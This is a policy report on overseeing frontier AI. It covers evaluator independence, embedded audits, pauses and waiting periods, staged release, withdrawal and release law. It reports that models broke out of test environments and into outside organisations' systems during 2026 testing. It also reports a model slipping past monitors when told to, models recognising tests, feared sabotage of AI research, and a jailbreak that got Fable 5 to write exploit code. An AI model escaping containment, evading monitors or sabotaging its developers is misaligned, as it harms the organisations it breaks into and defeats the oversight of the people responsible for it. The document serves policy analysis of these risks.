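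Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work. But American public companies still choose and pay their own accountants, so such a body would limit the conflict of interest without removing it. Some of the proposal's many co-authors also have a conflict of interest, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and could expect more work if companies adopted it.

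### Short notice and secrecy

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators who already work inside the company wouldn't have to start from scratch each time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate a concern.

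But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may start to think like them. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who have learned how the company works. Quarterly reports can also come out too late for a release. If a company finishes a model a week after one report and launches it a month later, the model will have been on sale for almost two months when the next report comes out.

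Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies sometimes have good reasons for it. The details that prove a safeguard is weak may help a criminal get around it. Evaluators accept some delay in publishing for this reason, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws. But the same rules can also hide embarrassing facts. Earlier in the week that Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

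The usual remedy is to let evaluators say what they couldn't see or publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further than most, because OpenAI can't make Apollo remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will know that evidence is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds. Giving the full report to a government institute as well as the company's board would help, though companies may share less if they expect officials to read everything.

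### Too few experts

METR has six people inside Anthropic, is taking on two assessments at OpenAI, and reviews reports for both. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants it to grow as the models become more capable.

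Accreditation and more funding could bring new evaluators into the field. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations combine their expertise, so that a biosecurity group and a software security firm could audit a model together. But rapid growth may lower standards, and some remedies for conflicts of interest make the shortage of evaluators worse. If someone who leaves OpenAI has to wait a year before joining an evaluator, the evaluator goes a year without one of the few people who know how such a company operates.

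More staff won't help if managers ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. A company could address this by promising to answer the evaluators' objections in writing before it releases a model. Its answers could still be bad, but the evaluators would have a chance to respond before the release.

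### Political pressure

Government testers don't depend on a developer for their salaries, but they do depend on politicians. In 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, then head of the US AI Safety Institute, described its mission as fuelling American innovation while preventing malicious use. Those aims conflict when a test gives officials a reason to delay an American company's most important product. The next administration removed "Safety" from the institute's name, which shows how easily a new government can change its priorities, though it doesn't prove that anyone has softened a test result.

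Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments. But using private auditors brings back the problem of who pays them. Another option is an agency whose leaders serve fixed terms and must publish their findings. This would make political interference harder, but would also make it harder for voters to correct an agency that was too strict or too lenient.

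Testing by two governments offers some protection, because one institute could publish a result that the other preferred to keep quiet. But the British institute might hesitate to publish such a result about an American company, since it relies on the company's goodwill for access to its next model.

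## Oversight before training and internal use

An evaluator who first sees a model a few weeks before its release can't prevent harm that the model does earlier. In 2026, models from four leading developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Some researchers and companies now want checks before developers use a new model internally, and even before they continue training it.

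### The break-ins of 2026

In July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it didn't name. Its staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs.

Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a test by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Meta blamed a mistake in the test's setup, which gave the model access to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

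The harm reported in these cases was unauthorised access, and Amodei called the economic damage at Hugging Face minimal. How the break-ins came to light is more worrying. A victim noticed the one at Hugging Face, Anthropic found its three by searching old records, and the public waited about four months to hear about Google's. Outsiders can't always tell whose model is responsible. In September, Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI's agents.

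A rule that applied only at release wouldn't have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during the kind of testing such a rule requires. A stricter rule might even have led to more break-ins if developers had responded by running more hacking tests in the same poorly isolated environments. Testing a capable model can itself be dangerous, like laboratory work with a live virus, so testers need to isolate the model from real systems.

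### How OpenAI contains its models now

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and checked each project before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps first.

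OpenAI also monitors the models more closely. Automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep going for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

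OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident to see whether the new system would have caught it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI improved the system after learning about the incident.

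A real incident in September is better evidence. A model reached the internet during training, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than waiting for a victim to complain, but containment had failed again, and monitoring only limited how long the failure lasted.

Strict isolation may also make it easier for a model to recognise a test, because the model can't reach the real internet. Developers may have to accept somewhat less realistic tests in return for safer ones.

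### Why internal use matters

A model can affect the world without escaping or going on sale, because a developer's staff can use it to build the next model. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI models help produce better models, which then help produce still better ones. People still direct this work. Amodei thinks that models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

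METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders can't check these estimates thoroughly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

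AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the danger that future models could sabotage AI research and train the next model to serve their aims instead of their developer's. A check just before release would come too late to prevent this, and the evaluators would be examining a model that an untrustworthy model had helped train.

### Checks before internal use and further training

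Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, the company's ability to monitor it, and security. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's plan would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

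Thezvi supports this but asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He worries that a company could follow the letter of the rule without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. He would still give the government the power to block, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

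On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

It makes sense to check before continuing a training run, as well as before starting one, because the model changes during training. Evidence from the first week that a test environment can contain the model may no longer apply in the fifth week if the model has become much better at hacking.

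OpenAI's guidelines include several specific measures, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks.
- They should track how often it recognises tests, and set levels at which this would block further progress.
- Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, and monitors that rely on the reasoning would miss it.
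- Developers should keep records of the model's activity that nobody can alter.
- The alert system should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still be careless about how its staff use the finished model. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that the plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full, though he isn't sure it would be enough. OpenAI requires a separate review before internal use, but its own staff and its foundation's board committee oversee these decisions rather than an outside authority.

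AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on the total risk a company may create, with outside assessors enforcing it. Its example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. A 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year, so even a limit that sounds strict could permit a very large risk. The organisation accepts that this system would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to run well.

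### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period is simpler because nobody has to calculate a risk. After a developer trains a more capable model, it must wait a fixed time before using the model for certain kinds of work. The main proposals differ in how long the wait is and which kinds of work it blocks.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
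| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater abilities | Those substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait |
| Blocked | Research to make future models more capable | The same | All internal use except safety testing |
| Still allowed | Security, alignment and safety work, once the model is cleared for internal use | Work that doesn't make future models more capable | Safety testing, and further training of the model itself |

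Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and clears it for internal use on 6 March. Security staff could use it from 6 March to look for flaws in the company's software, but researchers trying to make the next model more capable would have to wait until 15 March. Under the proposed law, they would have to wait until 30 April or 30 May. They could keep using the previous model, so their work would slow down but not stop.

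In annawang's version, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and the waiting period starts when the auditor receives it. Changing the weights would change the hash, so the auditor could check that the model in use was the one that had completed the waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was too weak for the rule to apply would face a penalty.

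The proposal makes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could stop it, the auditor could allow early use of only that version, and only for that purpose. The proposal also lets the developer train further versions during the wait. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also keep discovering better training methods in the meantime, which could lead to a bigger jump in capability when training resumed.

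Two weeks is longer than many outside evaluators have had with a model before its release, but some problems take more time to find. Annawang suggests lengthening the wait as more models work in large groups, work for long periods or remember earlier tasks. A short test can miss behavior like the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model, which the company discovered only through internal use.

Lifland estimates that if developers applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the policies than for predicting dates. They also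 cover only the length of the delay, and its value depends on what safety researchers manage to do with the extra time.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays.

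In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. This appears to be the incident that OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes. In a separate case at about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the paused training. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

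Anthropic's delay came before pre-training instead of interrupting a run. The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 and, Mathur reports, transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also began to assess, before adopting major new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor. Separately, Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

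Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the next model may start training later but learn faster. The delay's value lies mostly in the security work, which could matter a great deal if it stops someone from stealing the model.

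### Can outsiders verify a pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the company's 14-day wait. Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check the dates, record which projects used the new model or publish those records.

Annawang's fingerprints would solve part of this problem by showing when the wait began for a particular model, but a dishonest company could still use the model secretly before the wait was over. To catch this, an auditor would need records of internal use and a way to tell when staff were using AI to do AI research. METR's team inside Anthropic has access that might make such checks possible, but most AI companies have no comparable team of outsiders.

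The exemption for safety work is even harder to police. Suppose an engineer uses a new model to find mistakes in the software that trains Anthropic's models. Fixing them might make training safer, but it might also make it faster. Anthropic decides for itself whether this counts as safety work, and in a close race it would be tempted to say yes. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Another solution is annawang's broader ban, which permits only safety testing. This leaves much less to argue about, but it would also prevent defenders from using the model to repair the company's software.

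### Will rivals keep going?

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed important work without waiting for others to do the same. In June, before those delays, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one, let alone China. He was too pessimistic about individual companies, but he may still be right about the industry as a whole.

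Restraint that depends on a rival's behaviour can end quickly. In late September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or its less powerful Sol model. OpenAI triggered that exception when it launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

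Amodei proposes making the rules compulsory. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for one of them, but a law would hold them all back equally. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. If Lifland's estimate is right, a 60-to-90-day wait would set back progress towards automated AI research by about two months, a third of a six-month lead. That seems acceptable, but a much longer wait might not be.

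Lifland expects that reducing the danger from superintelligent AI to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks it should resume only if the negotiations fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, and nobody has good evidence on that.

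### Safety research needs capable models

Some safety problems appear only in capable models, so a developer that stops training or using them may also stop learning how to control them. OpenAI's August restrictions interrupted some testing of Astra along with other work. The company responded by moving safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first. The waiting periods mostly avoid this problem because safety testing can continue during them.

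OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and a model is no less dangerous when the person running it has good intentions. Safety researchers can reasonably skip the waiting period, but they still need the isolation and monitoring. Anthropic's exemption partly reflects this, since safety staff can use a new model only after the company has cleared it for internal use. Testing before that decision needs the strictest containment, because that is when people know least about the model.

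## Releasing in stages and withdrawing a model

A developer that has finished its tests can release a model in stages instead of keeping it in the laboratory or giving it to everyone at once. Staged release is the main compromise between people who want more study before release and people who think some faults appear only in use. It provides evidence from real users while someone can still stop a wider release.

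Staged release works as a compromise only if the developer can still decide to delay or cancel the next stage. If it has already promised everyone access on a set date, the early stage only gives some users the model sooner.

### How to run a staged release

Who should get a model first depends on the developer's purpose. The developer needs a random sample of the model's eventual users to find ordinary faults, because enthusiasts who volunteer for trials tend to ask different questions. One small group can't serve this purpose well and also give defenders a head start against hackers, which requires early access for the people who maintain important software.

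The developer must then decide what to watch. The trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured whether people liked it, which was the wrong measure. Monitoring can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and that Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. A developer can test its monitors by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the monitors catch.

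Before anyone uses the model, the developer should write down which results would permit the next stage, which would trigger withdrawal, and who decides. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to Astra's hacking skills once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could tell when that condition had been met. A clearer hypothetical rule would be to expand access after 30 days if the model had wrongly refused fewer than 1% of defenders' requests and had given no attacker serious help.

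Finally, the developer has to be able to withdraw the model. To do that, it needs the previous version ready to run, enough computers to run it for everyone, and customers who know that the new version may be withdrawn.

### A worked pilot

Suppose a model has a fault that occurs once in a million uses. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3 million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 10,000 people in a pilot each use the model 10 times a day, the pilot reaches 3 million uses in 30 days, and the developer should expect about three failures. Without a pilot, at 1.2 billion uses a week, the same fault would cause about 1,200 failures a week.

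The table gives an example of a release in three stages, again with 10 uses per person per day.

| Users | Days | Total uses | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Expected failures from a one-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 140,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 |
| 1 million | 7 | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 70 |

Releasing a model in small stages is slower, but it does less harm before the developer understands a failure. A million users would reach 3 million uses in about seven hours, but people take time to notice a failure and work out what it means. If that took a week, a million users would meet about 70 failures in the meantime, while 10,000 users would probably meet one or none.

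These figures assume somebody notices every failure. If users and monitors catch only one in ten, the 30-day pilot has a 26% chance of revealing the fault. To get back to 95%, the developer would need 100,000 users for 30 days, or the original 10,000 for 300 days.

A pilot is also better at discovering a fault than at measuring how often it occurs. Three failures in 3 million uses are compatible with a true rate from about one in 5 million to one in 340,000. A developer that had set its limit at one in a million couldn't tell whether the model met it.

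### What a pilot misses

A pilot with American office workers may not include anyone who asks in Hausa how much paracetamol to give a baby. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing participants from more places and backgrounds, but it still has to guess which differences between people matter.

Criminals are harder to include in a small early release. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, a random group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, while a service with 1.2 billion users has about 1,200. Vetting the first users lowers the chance further. An attacker who does get in may keep a trick secret until the model is available to everyone. Developers therefore pay red-teamers to act as attackers, though red-teamers may miss some attacks too.

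Some social effects take longer to appear than a pilot allows, and others appear only when more people use the model. A trial with one pupil can't show a school what will happen when every pupil has a new chatbot. That pupil's essays may improve without the teacher changing anything, but if the whole class has the chatbot, she may have to stop setting essays. For effects like these, general release is another stage, and the developer should keep monitoring them after it.

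### Four staged releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have used stages in quite different ways.

| Model | First access | Wider access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest version published, February 2019 | Largest version published, November 2019 | Nine months |
| GPT-3 | Approved applicants, June 2020 | No waiting list in supported countries, November 2021 | 17 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, April 2026 | Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, June 2026 | Nine weeks |
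| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, September 2026 | Paying customers, without advanced hacking help | Days, by OpenAI's plan |

With GPT-2, OpenAI worried mainly about fake news and spam, and it published four versions of increasing size. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that readers had given text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the second largest. A detector could recognise the largest version's text about 95% of the time, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. These findings were useful evidence that the last step, from the second largest version to the largest, was small. But OpenAI had published the weights, so it couldn't see what people were doing with the smaller versions on their own computers.

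OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and approved customers one by one, partly to sell access and partly so that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. It had worried most about political disinformation, but in a 2022 account of what it had learned, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model in a much wider range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that developers can learn from limited use, because OpenAI found problems it hadn't expected and could act on them.

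With Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead aimed to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. It gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated as serious. The model also flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

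More importantly, finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software. It counted 75 as fixed, though it thought it had probably missed some fixes and expected many more soon. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A head start does little to help defenders if they spend it reading bug reports rather than fixing flaws.

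The move to general release was less orderly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company still hadn't developed the safeguards it needed. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may well have been ready. But neither post gave a measurable test of readiness, so outsiders had to take the company's word that the safeguards were ready.

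OpenAI restricted Astra for much the same reason. The first users with full access to its hacking skills included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), everyone else was to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". A few days is too short for the pilot described above. OpenAI also told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would give it time to add computing capacity, so caution wasn't the only reason for it. Even this short wait annoyed customers, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

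OpenAI had expected Astra's restrictions to get in the way of some legitimate work. Two months later, some security researchers complained that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage to attackers, who could use open-weights models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). By then, OpenAI was offering a limited number of customers a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, with stricter identity checks. It said this model was better than Astra at most security tasks, even those that Astra didn't refuse.

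Anthropic also gives different users different safeguards. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. This may be sensible, but it is not really a staged release, because the public may never get the version with looser safeguards.

### Ways to withdraw a model

The quickest way to withdraw a hosted model is usually to restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. A rollback requires an earlier version that still works and doesn't have the same fault. If there isn't one, the developer can suspend the model completely, block certain uses, or limit it to trusted customers.

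First, somebody has to report the problem, whether a user who sees odd answers, a security researcher who finds a way past the safeguards, or a victim who notices an attack. They need somewhere to send reports, and someone at the company must have the authority to act on them at any hour. Anthropic has set up a reward-style reporting programme through the company HackerOne for ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

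Withdrawal also hurts people who rely on a model. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 because newer models have replaced it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), one user called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research, and another planned to cancel a subscription. Those users had notice, but a business that loses a model overnight may have to stop work. This is a good reason to withdraw a faulty model early, before many businesses depend on it.

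### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The US government caused the best-known suspension of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

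The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't give details of its concern. Anthropic inferred the reason from conversations with officials and from the report.

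Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the model added almost no risk. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow tricks like this would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every trick.

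The company retrained one of its filters, which then blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the American testing institute, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the problem look small. If officials didn't know how far the trick went, a short suspension was a defensible precaution, because they could reverse it. But an order based on nationality didn't fit the danger well, since an American criminal could use the same trick. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people repairing important software. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks, and partners elsewhere waited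 longer.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for judging such tricks. It would rate each trick on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Fable 5's problem would presumably score low on at least the first two. With an agreed scale, officials and developers could decide in advance which scores justify a warning, a new filter or a suspension. The companies shouldn't make that decision alone, since they lose money whenever a model goes offline.

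### Why open weights allow none of this

If Fable 5 had been an open-weights model, the order of 12 June would have achieved very little. Anthropic could have removed the model from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The company couldn't have switched those users back to an older version, added a filter or seen who was using the trick. It could have published a repaired version, but criminals would have had no reason to install it.

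A developer can still stage part of the release. It can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or host the full model for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights. Hosting can reveal ordinary faults, but not what people will do after they remove the safeguards, so the developer also has to test the model without those safeguards and treat publication as final.

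The permanence of open weights also benefits some users. People who prefer GPT-5.6 could keep using it if OpenAI had published its weights, and foreign businesses that lost Fable 5 in one evening now have good reason to want a model that no government can switch off. But that permanence also means that nobody can take a dangerous model away from a criminal.

### Does early access favour large companies?

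Fortune (2026) reported that the first partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Smaller companies could reasonably object that some of the world's richest businesses got the best security tool first. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so a developer may be tempted to give early access to good customers instead of the people who most need help.

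There is a reasonable case for starting with large companies, since a dentist with three computers also benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows. According to its launch announcement, Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in free use across the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

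That criterion makes sense for choosing the first 200 organisations, but it leaves out a town's water company whose old software nobody else uses. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. A developer could make early access fairer by publishing its criteria, reserving places for small organisations, and requiring partners to share fixes that others need. It could also pay people to make the fixes, since the volunteers who maintain open-source software already have more reports than they can handle.

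Refusals cause a similar problem for defenders without special access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them found models often refused their requests. A large bank can complete a vetting process more easily than a student who finds flaws in her spare time, although the student may be just as good at finding them.

### Do rivals make the delay pointless?

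Limiting a model to selected users gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. OpenAI was faster. In May, its GPT-5.5 completed one of the same simulated attacks as Mythos Preview, though less often.

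Delaying a release also sets the developer back. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

If attackers will soon have a similar model whatever the developer does, defenders have even more reason to use the time before then. Suppose a rival will release an unprotected model in six months. Giving only selected defenders access to the developer's model now would let them use those six months to fix security flaws, whereas releasing it to everyone would let attackers use it too. The benefit depends on how many flaws the defenders fix. Security researchers usually allow 90 days for repairs before they publish a flaw, so a six-month lead leaves enough time, but a one-month lead often wouldn't.

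The developer should base the length of the first stage on how quickly defenders can install fixes, and shorten it if a rival catches up. Once criminals can download an equally capable model without safeguards, the developer does more harm than good by withholding its model from honest defenders. It may still need to keep its filters for everyone else, because a well-run hosted model can be easier to use than a stolen or altered one.

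## Whether the law should require approval before release

As of December 2026, neither American nor EU law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring it. Some politicians, researchers and company leaders want other governments to have a similar power, but to guard against different dangers.

A law could require a company to get someone else's approval before releasing a model, to test the model, to disclose the test results, or to let outsiders audit its work. A company could meet the last three requirements and still be free to release a model that tests had shown to be dangerous.

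### What the law requires now

| | Approval before release | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, services open to the public | Yes, in practice | Yes | To the regulator | Optional |
| EU, most capable models | No | Yes | Mostly to the regulator | Usually, under a voluntary code |
| California, frontier models | No | The company chooses its tests | To the public | No |
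| US federal order | No | Voluntary, for hacking skills | None to the public | No |

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services open to the Chinese public, but not to models that a company uses only for research or internally. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. This is formally a filing, but it works like a licence because the company can't open the service until the authorities accept it.

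A Chinese technical standard calls for providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. That threshold may be enough to keep most forbidden opinions out of a chatbot, but a safeguard that let through one in ten requests for help with a weapon would be nearly useless. China has shown that a government can run an approval system for hundreds of services, but this isn't evidence that approval prevents disasters.

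The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the day of release, but they don't have to wait for a response before releasing the model. They also use outside evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

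Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. EU law therefore relies on a power to stop a model after release, which works if the developer hosts the model but not if it has published the weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting government check their claims. The law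 is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In California, two bills from 2025 proposed a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405) and, as first written, a system in which state-licensed private bodies could certify models, giving their developers some protection from lawsuits (SB 813). Neither proposal would have required certification before release.

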